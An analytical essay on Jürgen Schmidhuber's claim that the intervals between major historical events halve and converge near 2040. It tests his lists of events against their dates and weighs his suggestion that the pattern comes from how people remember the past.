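# Jürgen Schmidhuber's claim that history converges around 2040, and his doubt that memory creates the pattern

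## The claim and its first form, a list of computing breakthroughs

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that can retain information over long sequences, which he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. He has long worked at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) also lists an affiliation with KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia.

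Schmidhuber claims that the intervals between the most important events in history keep halving. Such intervals add up to a finite time, so if the pattern holds, the events must converge on one date. He puts that date near 2040 and calls it Omega (Ω). In 2003 he based the claim on four breakthroughs in computing. In 2006 he extended the list to twelve entries covering 40,000 years, and in the same paper he wondered whether the pattern only reflects how people remember the past.

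### Where the idea came from

The name Omega comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He held that evolution was drawing life and human thought together towards a final point of unity, which he called the Omega point and identified with Christ. Schmidhuber keeps the name and the idea of convergence but drops the theology, and his arithmetic does not depend on Teilhard.

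The other word for such a date is "singularity", which in mathematics means a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He wrote one sentence about this, gave no date or rate, and did not record which of the two men used the phrase, though later writers usually credit von Neumann.

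Elsewhere in the memoir, Ulam wrote that von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail and made forecasts by projecting it forward. Ulam called this a sort of "analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function past the region where it was first defined. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come.

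In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt to write about the singularity in print. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he forecast that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. In a second version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the imminent creation of such intelligence the precise cause of the change.

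Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, credits Ulam with the term "historic singularity" (Ulam's own wording was slightly different) and Vinge with popularizing it. He takes from Ulam the idea that history as a whole might behave like a function with a breaking point, and from Vinge the expectation that machines will cause the break. Vinge, however, argues from a cause, the building of a mind better than ours, after which prediction fails. Schmidhuber derives his date from the gaps between past events, whatever produced them, and only then adds AI as the likely content of the last few revolutions.

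Schmidhuber published his first list in 2003, two years before the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, so the list does not draw on that book. Kurzweil bases his case partly on hardware. His chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars buys. In 2006 Schmidhuber cited the book for its forecast that computers would soon far exceed the brain in raw power. He also cited Kurzweil's pooled lists of historical milestones, which he distrusted for the same reason he distrusted his own.

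### How infinitely many intervals fit into a finite time

Suppose the second event in a series comes 8 years after the first, the third comes 4 years after the second, and the intervals keep halving forever. The events after the first then fall at years 8, 12, 14, 15, 15.5, 15.75 and so on. Each interval covers half the time left until year 16, so infinitely many events happen before year 16, coming ever closer to it without reaching it.

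Such a sum is a geometric series, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor *r*. If the first term is *a* and *r* is between 0 and 1, the sum is *a*/(1 − *r*). In the example, *r* = 1/2, so the sum is 2*a*, or 16 years. If each interval were only a tenth shorter than the last (*r* = 0.9), the sum would be ten times the first interval, and if the intervals stopped shrinking, there would be no end date.

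When each interval is half as long as the one before, all the intervals still to come add up to the length of the last completed one. In the example, the 2-year interval ends in year 14, and exactly 2 years remain. So anyone who trusts the halving can date Omega by adding the time between the last two events to the year of the latest one.

### The list of 2003

The first version of the forecast appears at the end of *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), a technical paper about prediction, search and learning. After eleven sections on methods that are optimal in some provable sense, many of them from his own laboratory, Schmidhuber asked how long these ideas would take to have their full effect. He answered by extrapolating from the moments he picked out as the greatest in the history of computing.

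| Breakthrough | Date | Time since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator, followed by those of Pascal and Leibniz | 1623 | |
| Charles Babbage's concept of a programmable computer | 1834–1840 | roughly two centuries |
| Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof and computation, which Alan Turing reformulated in 1936; Konrad Zuse's working programmable computer | 1931–1941 | one century |
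| Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web | 1990 | half a century |

Each breakthrough, he observed, came roughly twice as fast as the last. The next should therefore follow after a quarter of a century, in 2015, and the remaining ones faster and faster until an Omega point around 2040. He stated only the first step and the end point. The sum that connects them is

1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 1990 + 50 = 2040.

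The forecast puts radical changes in 2015, in 2027 or 2028, late in 2033 and late in 2036. The intervals soon become too short for people to make such changes. The fifteenth after 1990 lasts about thirteen hours. Presumably nobody, Schmidhuber included, expects a revolution on the scale of the Web in that time, so the charitable reading is that the halving continues for a few more steps and then something else happens.

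Schmidhuber called the result a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". His caution is justified. Because he dates the third entry only to a span of ten years, the last interval could be anything from 49 to 59 years. With the factor fixed at exactly one half, that puts Omega between 2039 and 2049. Calculating the factor from the dates instead, by dividing the last interval by the one before, gives 2031 (using 1834 for Babbage and 1941 for Zuse) or 2099 (using 1840 for Babbage and 1931 for Gödel). Four events give three intervals and only two ratios between them, which is very little evidence for an infinite series.

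Schmidhuber knew that the fifty years after Zuse looked busy. Theory advanced, and relays gave way to tubes, then to single transistors, then to large numbers of transistors on one chip. He left all of this off his list as "rather predictable, incremental progress without radical shake-up events". The pattern depends on that decision. If the transistor of 1948 counted as a breakthrough, the half century would split into intervals of 7 and 42 years, the second six times as long as the first.

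Schmidhuber explained the exclusion a few years later by separating trivial predictions, which extend a current trend, from nontrivial ones, which anticipate a breakthrough that most people will not believe in until it happens. Faster switches belong with the trends. The Web counts as a breakthrough because very few scientists or science fiction authors saw it coming in 1985, and those few had no influence. This reasonable distinction explains why a list of breakthroughs should leave out a great deal of important work. But it is hard to apply consistently in hindsight, when any development is easy to call predictable, and Schmidhuber names nobody who predicted the chip in 1941.

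Schmidhuber noted that 2015 was also when the fastest computers would match the brain in raw computing power, according to common estimates based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hardware trends of this kind had better data behind them than the list did. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997 and found that computing power per dollar at first grew a thousandfold every 20 years and later every 10. The agreement between the two dates is odd support for the list, since Schmidhuber had just ruled out steady hardware improvement as a source of revolutions.

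The next entry on the list was due in 2015. Schmidhuber was confident that this upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and something like his own Gödel machine, which he was researching at the time. A Gödel machine is a program that works on its task while also searching for a mathematical proof that a particular rewrite of its own code would serve its goal better. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

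### The paper of 2006

Schmidhuber posted the longer paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2006, and Springer printed it in 2007 in *Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, edited by Włodzisław Duch and Jacek Mańdziuk. His contribution to an AI anniversary meeting at Monte Verità, Switzerland, in July 2006 included a shorter account of the same pattern. An update, Schmidhuber (2012), appeared in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* with two hostile replies.

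The 2006 paper is mostly about the theory of AI, but it opens with the computing list, which sets the deadline. If the next revolution is due within about a decade and hardware will be ready by then, the remaining question is whether anyone will know how to program the machines. In the middle sections, Schmidhuber argues that theory and learning algorithms are keeping pace.

Schmidhuber's theoretical examples are universal problem solvers. One of these, by his colleague Marcus Hutter, solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program for it. Schmidhuber says the slowdown is a factor of at most 1 + ε, where ε can be any small positive number, plus a constant that does not depend on the problem instance. The constant may be enormous, and he concedes that practical applications may not be able to ignore it. For practical progress, he points to recurrent neural networks, whose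 internal loops let them store earlier inputs. LSTM networks trained from scratch on recordings of spoken digits did about as well as hidden Markov models, a statistical method then common in speech recognition.

These results are real, but they are weak evidence about the pace of progress. We can't infer from a theorem about an ideal solver when a usable one will be built, and the working systems of the time were small. Schmidhuber's main demonstration in 2003 was a general search program that learned the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. After a few days on a personal computer, the program found a method that works for any number of disks. It was tested on up to 30, which take over a billion moves even in the shortest solution. This was impressive for a general method, but far short of the self-improving machines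 that the timetable required.

The replies of 2012 address this gap. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello answered Schmidhuber that the hard part of AI is finding the right programs, and that faster computers do not solve this. They also charged that he had "tendentiously picked" his advances to suit the kind of AI he pursues, and the place of the Gödel machine in the 2003 forecast gives the charge some support. Their own picks have aged badly. They called IBM's question-answering system Watson the great AI achievement of the new millennium, dismissed neural networks as the wrong kind of AI, and promised to take notice when a machine could debate them in real time, which language models now can. Aaron Sloman objected that benchmark victories in tasks such as reading handwriting showed nothing about animal or human intelligence, and asked for a robot that could build a toy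 crane from a picture. Neither he nor the other three checked Schmidhuber's dates or the intervals between them.

Schmidhuber's dates for Omega vary slightly even within the 2006 paper. In the introduction, which repeats the computing list, he expects Omega "between 2030 and 2040". In the last section, where he traces the pattern back to the first modern humans, he sets it at 2040 and describes the introduction as having said "around 2040". A ten-year difference hardly affects where the bow and arrow falls in the pattern, but it matters a good deal for events close to Omega. If Omega is 2040, only two of the predicted revolutions come before 2030, and the infinitely many others all fall between 2030 and 2040.

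## How twelve entries in human history are made to meet at 2040

In his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber counts human history backwards from 2040, which he calls Omega, in lifetimes of about 80 years. Average lives were often shorter, mostly because so many children died, but he points out that many people have reached that age throughout recorded history. The first entry on his list lies 2⁹ = 512 lifetimes, or 40,960 years, before Omega, and each later entry is half as far from Omega as the one before. As events, he chose what he calls the subjects of the major chapters in history books.

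Schmidhuber gives only each entry's distance from 2040, in lifetimes. The dates below come from subtracting these distances from 2040, and the ranges allow an error of 10 percent of each distance.

| Entry | Lifetimes before Omega | Implied date | Range at 10 percent | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁹ = 512 | 38,900 BC | 43,000–34,800 BC | Modern humans start colonizing the world from Africa |
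| 2 | 2⁸ = 256 | 18,400 BC | 20,500–16,400 BC | Bow and arrow; hunting revolution |
| 3 | 2⁷ = 128 | 8200 BC | 9200–7200 BC | Agriculture; first permanent settlements |
| 4 | 2⁶ = 64 | 3100 BC | 3600–2600 BC | Sumer and Egypt; writing |
| 5 | 2⁵ = 32 | 520 BC | 777–265 BC | Greek democracy, science, philosophy and art; Old Testament; major Asian religions; high civilizations in China and India |
| 6 | 2⁴ = 16 | AD 760 | 632–888 | Printing in China; spread of Islamic science and culture |
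| 7 | 2³ = 8 | 1400 | 1336–1464 | Largest empire ever, from Korea to Germany; Chinese, then European voyages; gunpowder and guns in China; Renaissance; Western printing; Reformation; start of the Scientific Revolution |
| 8 | 2² = 4 | 1720 | 1688–1752 | Enlightenment; progress in the sciences; first flying machines; steam engines and the start of the industrial revolution |
| 9 | 2 | 1880 | 1864–1896 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, modern chemistry; germ theory; genetics and evolution; peak of European colonialism |
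| 10 | 1 | 1960 | 1952–1968 | Post-war society and pop culture; peak of the population explosion; first commercial computers and spacecraft; structure of DNA |
| 11 | 1/2 | 2000 | 1996–2004 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web; a mathematical theory of universal AI |
| 12 | 1/4 | 2020 | 2018–2022 | Still to come in 2006 |

For entry 12, Schmidhuber only refers the reader back to his introduction, where he expects the next radical change by 2015. That date is outside the range, because it is 25 years before Omega rather than 20. In the companion paper for the anniversary meeting, he gives "around 2020" and says that by then many computers will have substantially more raw power than a human brain. He also adds a thirteenth entry for about 2030, when practical Gödel machines might set off a runaway evolution of self-improving minds.

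### What a margin of 10 percent lets in

Schmidhuber asks the reader to allow each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", without saying 10 percent of what. He presumably means 10 percent of the time left until Omega, which allows four thousand years either way for the first entry and four years for entry 11. Ten percent of the calendar year would give 1960 a margin of almost two centuries either way, which is too wide to be useful.

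Entry 7 shows the difficulty best. Its range, 1336 to 1464, includes Western printing, which Schmidhuber dates to around 1444, and the great Chinese fleets, which sailed between 1405 and 1433. But the Mongol Empire reached its greatest extent in the late 13th century and had broken up well before 1400. Chinese guns also go back to the 13th century. Columbus sailed in 1492, the Reformation began in 1517, and the Scientific Revolution is usually dated from 1543, when Copernicus published. The events in this entry span more than 250 years, about 40 percent of its distance to Omega.

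Other entries also mix hits and misses. Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 fits entry 8, but the first balloon flights with passengers (1783) and Watt's improved engine come too late. Otto's combustion engine and Koch's work on germs fit entry 9, but Darwin published slightly too early, in 1859, and the European empires reached their largest size too late, around the First World War. The first commercial computers went on sale in 1951, one year too early for entry 10. The Web, which Schmidhuber himself dates to 1990, is six years too early for entry 11.

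The dates of the two oldest entries fit the evidence less well. Most genetic estimates put the main dispersal from Africa at roughly 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, and people had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, perhaps earlier. Schmidhuber's date of about 41,000 years ago fits Europe better, and elsewhere in the paper he starts his history with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. His date for the bow falls between the ages of the earliest possible arrowheads and the oldest surviving arrows. Small stone points from Sibudu Cave in South Africa, which several archaeologists interpret as arrowheads, are more than 60,000 years old, and similar points from the Mandrin rock shelter in France are about 54,000 years old. The oldest surviving arrows, from Stellmoor in northern Germany, are about 11,000 to 12,000 years old.

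How impressive the hits are depends on how likely they are by chance. On a logarithmic scale of time, each halving of the distance to Omega is a step of the same length, ln 2 = 0.693. The range around each entry runs from 0.9 to 1.1 times its distance to Omega, which has length ln(1.1/0.9) = 0.201. The ranges therefore cover 0.201/0.693, or about 29 percent, of the scale, so an event placed on it at random has about a 29 percent chance of landing inside one.

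If an entry bundles seven such events, the probability that all seven miss is 0.71⁷, or about 9 percent. A reader who checks the entry by looking for any event that fits will therefore find one about 91 percent of the time. Entries 1 and 2 each name essentially one event, so they have fewer chances to fit, and both look like misses.

A stricter test counts only the event that Schmidhuber names first in each of the eleven past entries. On a generous reading, seven fall inside their ranges: agriculture, the first high civilizations, Greek democracy, Chinese printing, the Enlightenment, the second industrial revolution and post-war society. Random scatter would give about three, and would give seven or more less than 2 percent of the time, so the list does better than pure chance. I would not put much weight on this, because several of the seven are periods so long that they were almost certain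 to fall in range, and Schmidhuber chose all of them knowing their dates. His list needs to fit better than one an author could make by picking freely from thousands of candidates, and no simple calculation supplies that comparison.

### The last few entries fix the date

The list covers forty thousand years of history, but its early entries are compatible with almost any date for Omega, so it does not fix that date more firmly than four breakthroughs in computing do. If 1720, the implied date of entry 8, is taken as exact, a margin of 10 percent lets Omega lie anywhere between 2008 and 2072. The seven older entries allow far wider ranges, and only entries 9 to 11 narrow the date further.

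Three successive dates are enough to calculate Omega without assuming that the intervals halve. Call the dates *a*, *b* and *c*. If the distance to Omega shrinks by the same factor at each step, then

(Ω − *b*)/(Ω − *a*) = (Ω − *c*)/(Ω − *b*).

Multiplying out, the Ω² terms cancel, which leaves

Ω = (*ac* − *b*²)/(*a* + *c* − 2*b*).

The dates 1880, 1960 and 2000 give 2040 because Schmidhuber's scheme generated them. But 2000 is only an approximate date for the spread of personal computers and the Web. Replacing 2000 with 1990, the Web's date in the computing list, gives 2008. Replacing it with 2005, when about a billion people were online, gives roughly 2063, so a 15-year difference in one date moves Omega by about 55 years.

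The formula is so sensitive because it takes the shrinking factor from the same three dates. If the last date is 1990, the intervals are 80 and 30 years, which gives a factor of 0.375. If it is 2005, the intervals are 80 and 45 years, and the factor rises to 0.56. Fixing the factor at one half makes the formula less sensitive, but Omega still ranges from 2020 to 2050.

Schmidhuber also dates the Web differently in his two lists. In the computing list he places it 50 years before Omega, in 1990, but in the long list it belongs to an entry 40 years before Omega, which in effect dates it to 2000. Both lists end at 2040 only because of this difference.

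### The versions of 2012

In his update of the chapter, Schmidhuber (2012) keeps the dates but rewrites several of the events. Entry 5 now includes the "Axial Age", the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries in which several great religions and philosophies arose. It also includes the Persian Empire, which Schmidhuber calls the only empire ever to contain almost half of humankind. In 2006 he had said that the Mongol Empire probably included more than half. The Mongols stay in entry 7, now as the most dominant empire of the past 2,500 years, and the voyages follow "soon afterwards". Entry 8 now has "improved" steam engines, which fit the entry's date range less well than the first steam engines did.

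The update also has an entry for 2030, when Schmidhuber expects there to be roughly as many people as there are neurons in the grey matter of one brain. He wonders whether those people will be connected into a kind of super-brain, and he repeats the companion paper's question about Gödel machines.

He then remarks that after 10,000 years of civilization it would hardly matter if Omega were off by a few decades. That is true for the early entries, but it is a large concession for the recent ones. If Omega were 2070, entry 10 would fall in 1990 and entry 11 in 2030, and the events he lists for them would no longer fit.

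Of the two replies printed with the chapter, Sloman's does not discuss the historical pattern. Bringsjord and his co-authors discuss it only to deny that past intervals imply anything about a future singularity, which they say Schmidhuber has "magically divined".

Schmidhuber gives a different version of the list in *When creative machines overtake man* (2012), the transcript of a talk at TEDxLausanne that January. He starts 40,000 years before Omega and divides by four instead of two. This puts agriculture at 10,000 years before Omega, the Axial Age at 2,500, the Renaissance and the voyages of exploration at about 600, the late 19th century at two lifetimes and the digital revolution at half a lifetime. The next step is 10 years before Omega, in 2030.

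Dividing by four is the same as halving twice, so the new list keeps only every other entry from the old one. The dropped entries are the bow, writing, Chinese printing, the Enlightenment with its steam engines, the post-war world with its computers and spacecraft, and the entry for 2020. The omission of writing is surprising because Schmidhuber had called it the most important invention of recorded history. Without the 2020 entry, an audience in 2012 would have expected the next revolution ten years later than a reader of the chapter published that year would have.

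Fewer entries make the test harder. Ranges of 10 percent now cover only about 14 percent of logarithmic time, and seven random events would have a 67 percent chance of at least one hit, down from 91 percent. But Schmidhuber omits the error bar in the talk and says three times that an event comes "precisely" on the date the division gives.

### Back to the Big Bang

In 2014 Schmidhuber extended the division by four to the whole history of the universe. The fullest account is in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, where Schmidhuber starts with the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and keeps dividing. His first eight steps are:

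| Years before Omega | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.5 billion | Life on Earth |
| 900 million | Animal-like, mobile life |
| 220 million | Mammals |
| 55 million | Primates |
| 13 million | Hominids |
| 3.5 million | Stone tools |
| 800,000 | Controlled fire |
| 200,000 | Anatomically modern humans become prominent |

Several of these are well supported. The oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, although life itself may be older. One of the earliest known primates, *Teilhardina*, named after Teilhard de Chardin, lived about 56 million years ago. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, date from 3.3 million years ago, and Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel has good evidence of fire from nearly 800,000 years ago.

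Other entries depend on their wording. Undisputed animal fossils go back only about 600 million years, so 900 million works only if "animal-like" includes simpler organisms. "Hominids" can mean the human line after its split from the chimpanzees, some 6 or 7 million years ago, or all the great apes, whose ancestors separated from the gibbons perhaps 15 to 20 million years ago. Thirteen million years matches neither split, though some early great-ape fossils are about that old. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco put early *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000 years, so the figure of 200,000 fits only if "become prominent" means something later than first appearance.

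The later steps cover the same ground as the list of 2006, but they fall at different dates. Six developments appear in both.

| Development | Years before Omega, 2006 | Years before Omega, Big Bang version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans start colonizing the world | 40,960 | 50,000 |
| Agriculture and first settlements | 10,240 | 13,000 |
| Guns in China | 640 | 800 |
| Industrial revolution | 320 | 200 |
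| Germ theory of disease | 160 | 200 |
| World Wide Web | 40 | 50 |

Each date moves by more than a fifth, and in five of the six cases the 10 percent ranges around the two dates do not overlap. Some dates improve, and guns and the Web are now where historians would put them. But germ theory, which Schmidhuber himself assigns to the late 1800s, is now dated to about 1840. Writing, Greek democracy, printing and the Renaissance have no entry. In their place, the step at 3,300 years has a population explosion in the Iron Age.

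So the same history supports two different series that both end at 2040. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the Big Bang version assumes the date. Schmidhuber repeatedly divides the age of the universe by four and subtracts the results from an Omega he has already chosen. Moving Omega by a thousand years would not visibly change any step before agriculture.

The last step comes 13 years before Omega, so it would fall in 2027. In 2022 Schmidhuber dated it to about 2030, and in the December 2025 revision he dated it to about 2029. The revision also adds a shorter version in which each interval is roughly a thousandth of the one before: the Big Bang 13 billion years ago, the first hominids 13 million years ago, civilization 13 thousand years ago, and a revolutionary period of 13 years that may be about to begin.

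Schmidhuber says he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but that "only quarters seem to work". Trying several ratios and keeping the best one makes a good fit less surprising. Thirds also work better than he allows. Dividing 13.8 billion years by three gives 4.6 billion, when the Sun and the Earth formed. Further divisions give 511 million years (the Cambrian explosion of animal life), 57 million (primates), 19 million (the split between great apes and gibbons), 6.3 million (the split between humans and chimpanzees) and 2.1 million (*Homo erectus*). Later steps give 78,000 years, close to the age of the engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, and 321 years before 2040, or 1719, seven years after Newcomen's engine. Some steps, such as 170 million and 26,000 years, match no obvious event. Thirds converge on 2040 too, as any ratio would, because the dates are counted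 back from 2040.

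## The memory explanation

Counting back from 2040 explains why Schmidhuber's series end there, but not why he finds an important event at nearly every step. At the end of the 2006 paper, he gives three reasons to distrust the result: his own wishes, the period in which historians live, and the way people remember.

Schmidhuber admits that he would like to witness Omega. He was born in 1963 and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040; if he lived for 80 years, the unit he uses, he would die in 2043. He grants that this may lead him to notice patterns that suit him and ignore others. His later work gives some reason to suspect this bias. In the Big Bang version, he fills the step 50 years before Omega with the Web, the end of the Cold War, his own 1987 diploma thesis and his Munich group's papers of 1990 and 1991. But the evidence is against such a bias among AI forecasters in general.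 In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no tendency for forecasters to place it just inside their own lifetimes.

The doubt about historians concerns Kurzweil's lists of milestones, which all come from people of roughly the same period. People in earlier periods might have chosen quite different events. Schmidhuber later described how quickly such choices change in his own field. A history of AI written in the 1980s would have stressed theorem proving and expert systems, and one from the early 2000s, statistical methods such as support vector machines. One from the 2020s has to begin with neural networks and the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz published in 1676.

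The doubt about memory is the most far-reaching. If people remember the distant past in less detail than the recent past, history will seem to speed up for any observer in any century, even one who is honest and well read.

### A historian in 1525 and another in 1909

Schmidhuber imagines historians in 1525 looking back at Western printing (around 1444), the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second interval is half the first. If the halving continues, history converges 24 years after the Reformation, in 1540. The historians would have had other events to support the pattern, events they thought important but people have since mostly forgotten.

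Henry Adams is a real example of such a historian. In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he proposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last about 17 years and the "ethereal" phase about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase ran to 2000 instead, the limit would come around 2025. His formula differs from Schmidhuber's, but he also predicted that history would converge shortly after the time he was writing.

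### How memory could produce the halving

Schmidhuber suggests that, as a general rule, both individuals and societies give constant amounts of memory to "exponentially larger, adjacent time intervals" going back into the past. For example, the period from 4 to 8 lifetimes ago gets about as much memory as the period from 2 to 4 lifetimes ago, though it is twice as long.

Suppose one major event happens every ten years throughout history. Between 1 and 2 lifetimes ago (80 to 160 years) there were 8 such events, between 2 and 4 lifetimes ago there were 16, and between 256 and 512 lifetimes ago there were 2,048. If people remember one event from each period, they remember one in 8 from the most recent and one in 2,048 from the oldest. Each remembered event is then roughly twice as old as the next one, so the intervals between them roughly halve towards the present, even though major events were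 evenly spaced.

Under this rule, the chance that someone remembers an event of age *t* is proportional to 1/*t*. The expected number of remembered events between ages *a* and *b* is *c* ln(*b*/*a*), where the constant *c* is larger when people remember more overall. This number depends only on the ratio of the two ages, so the age of each remembered event is, on average, a fixed multiple of the age of the next more recent one. A more detailed history has a larger *c* and a shrinking factor closer to 1, but its intervals still shrink geometrically.

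If each interval in a series is half the one before, the time from the latest event to the point of convergence equals the last interval. Here that interval is *A* years and the latest event happened *A* years ago, so the series converges on today.

### The 1/n rule and the Speed Prior

Schmidhuber then mentions what he calls a similar kind of memory decay, in which all events older than *n* years share an amount of memory proportional to 1/*n*. It is less similar than he suggests, because the intervals between remembered events shrink towards the present but not by a constant factor. If each event takes one unit of memory and everything older than *n* years gets *M*/*n* units, there is room for one event of age *M* or more, two of age *M*/2 or more, and three of age *M*/3 or more. The remembered events have ages *M*, *M*/2, *M*/3, *M*/4 and so on. The first four intervals between them are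 *M*/2, *M*/6, *M*/12 and *M*/20, and the ratios of each interval to the one before are 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5.

Under the 1/*n* rule, if the oldest event is 40,960 years old, as on Schmidhuber's list, the twelfth is about 3,400 years old, so a list of twelve would stop before classical Athens. It would take 512 entries to reach an event one lifetime ago. The rule therefore can't explain a list with one entry per halving, unless the compiler throws away most of the recent entries. If the "harmonic proportions" Schmidhuber tried on the Big Bang timeline were the series *M*, *M*/2, *M*/3, he had tested this rule and rejected it.

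Schmidhuber mentions the 1/*n* rule because it resembles his Speed Prior, a way of assigning probabilities to data before seeing any. In *The New AI*, he assumes that a computer generates the data and that computing time is scarce, so data that take long to compute should be improbable. All data that need more than *n* steps share a total probability of at most about 1/*n*. In a simplified version with a coin, each head doubles the time a program may run, and the first tail stops it. Running for 1,024 steps requires ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

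The memory rule comes from replacing steps after the start of a computation with years before the present, and probability with memory. This is why Schmidhuber calls the prior "time-reversed". The resemblance is only formal, since he proposes no mechanism that would make brains or libraries follow the rule. It also doesn't support the equal-memory rule, which is the rule that produces halving.

### How books and people forget

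Schmidhuber cites no measurements of memory, but several research groups have since made some. Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, counted mentions of particular years in about five million books. Mentions of "1951" jumped in 1951, stayed high for about three years, fell by half over the next fifteen and then declined more slowly. That slowing fits the equal-memory rule, under which mentions halve between ages 10 and 20 and again between 20 and 40. But forgetting also became faster over time, which neither of Schmidhuber's rules allows for. Mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak, and mentions of "1973" took only 10.

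Cristian Candia and colleagues (2019), in *The Universal Decay of Collective Memory and Attention*, studied scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies. Attention to them fell quickly while people still talked about them, then slowly once only records preserved them. The fast stage lasted about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for biographies. A sum of two exponential curves fitted the data well. This resembles the equal-memory rule over a few decades but not over millennia, because an exponential curve halves in every period of the same length. With a half-life of 30 years, memory of classical Athens would have halved more than 80 times, leaving almost nothing. Schools and textbooks evidently keep the distant past from fading this way, but these data don't go back far enough to show how.

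James Liu and colleagues (2005) surveyed the longer span in *Social Representations of Events and People in World History Across 12 Cultures*. They asked students in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history. The answers were broadly similar across the samples and concentrated on the recent past and on politics and war. Students named the two world wars far more often than other events.

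This supports the memory explanation in general but fits Schmidhuber's list poorly. The world wars fall between his entries for 1880 and 1960, outside the 10 percent range of both. A list drawn from ordinary collective memory would have included them, so his list also depends on his own idea of what counts as a major chapter.

### A date that moves with the observer

If memory alone creates the pattern, a list made in 1525 should converge on 1525 and a list made in 2006 on 2006. If history really is accelerating towards 2040, careful observers in both years should find that it converges on 2040. The date of convergence can therefore distinguish the two explanations, but most of Schmidhuber's entries are too old to help tell them apart.

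| Entry | Years before 2040 | Years before 2006 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,960 | 40,926 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2,560 | 2,526 | 1% |
| 7 | 640 | 606 | 5% |
| 8 | 320 | 286 | 11% |
| 9 | 160 | 126 | 21% |
| 10 | 80 | 46 | 43% |
| 11 | 40 | 6 | 85% |

The first seven entries fit either date within a margin of 10 percent, and the eighth is borderline. Only the entries for 1880, 1960 and 2000 clearly fit 2040 better, and Schmidhuber chose their events to match a scale that already ended in that year.

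Someone who chose 2006 instead of 2040 could have made a respectable list too. Repeatedly halving the time left before 2006 gives 1686 (Newton's *Principia*, 1687), 1846 (the telegraph and Darwin's *Origin of Species*), 1926 (quantum mechanics and penicillin), 1966 (the Moon landing), 1986 (the Macintosh computer) and 1996 (the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep). The Macintosh appeared in 1984, just inside the range for 1986. These entries are no worse than many of Schmidhuber's, and they include Darwin's book, which came too early for his list. The recent entries can show whether 2006 or 2040 fits better only if someone fixes the events before choosing the scale.

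### Do independent lists help?

The best reply to the memory explanation is that other people have found a similar result. According to Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a global turning point near the middle of the 21st century.

Kurzweil pooled fifteen lists of milestones to show that the acceleration did not depend on one person's choices. But one of his main charts, the "canonical milestones", uses dates compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, so Kurzweil and Modis do not provide independent evidence.

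Modis and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov are a better pair to compare. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, compared their sources and found none in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works and 9 more were Russian translations. Neither knew of the other's list. Modis lists 27 milestones from the Milky Way to the Internet, and Panov lists 20 from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both lists.

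Korotayev fitted the curve 2.054/(2029 − *t*) to the number of milestones per year in Modis's list, where *t* is the calendar year. The curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation (R² = 0.999). It implies that each interval between milestones takes up just under half of the time left before 2029, so the intervals in Modis's list halve in almost the same way as those in Schmidhuber's. Panov's list gives a similar curve that ends in 2027.

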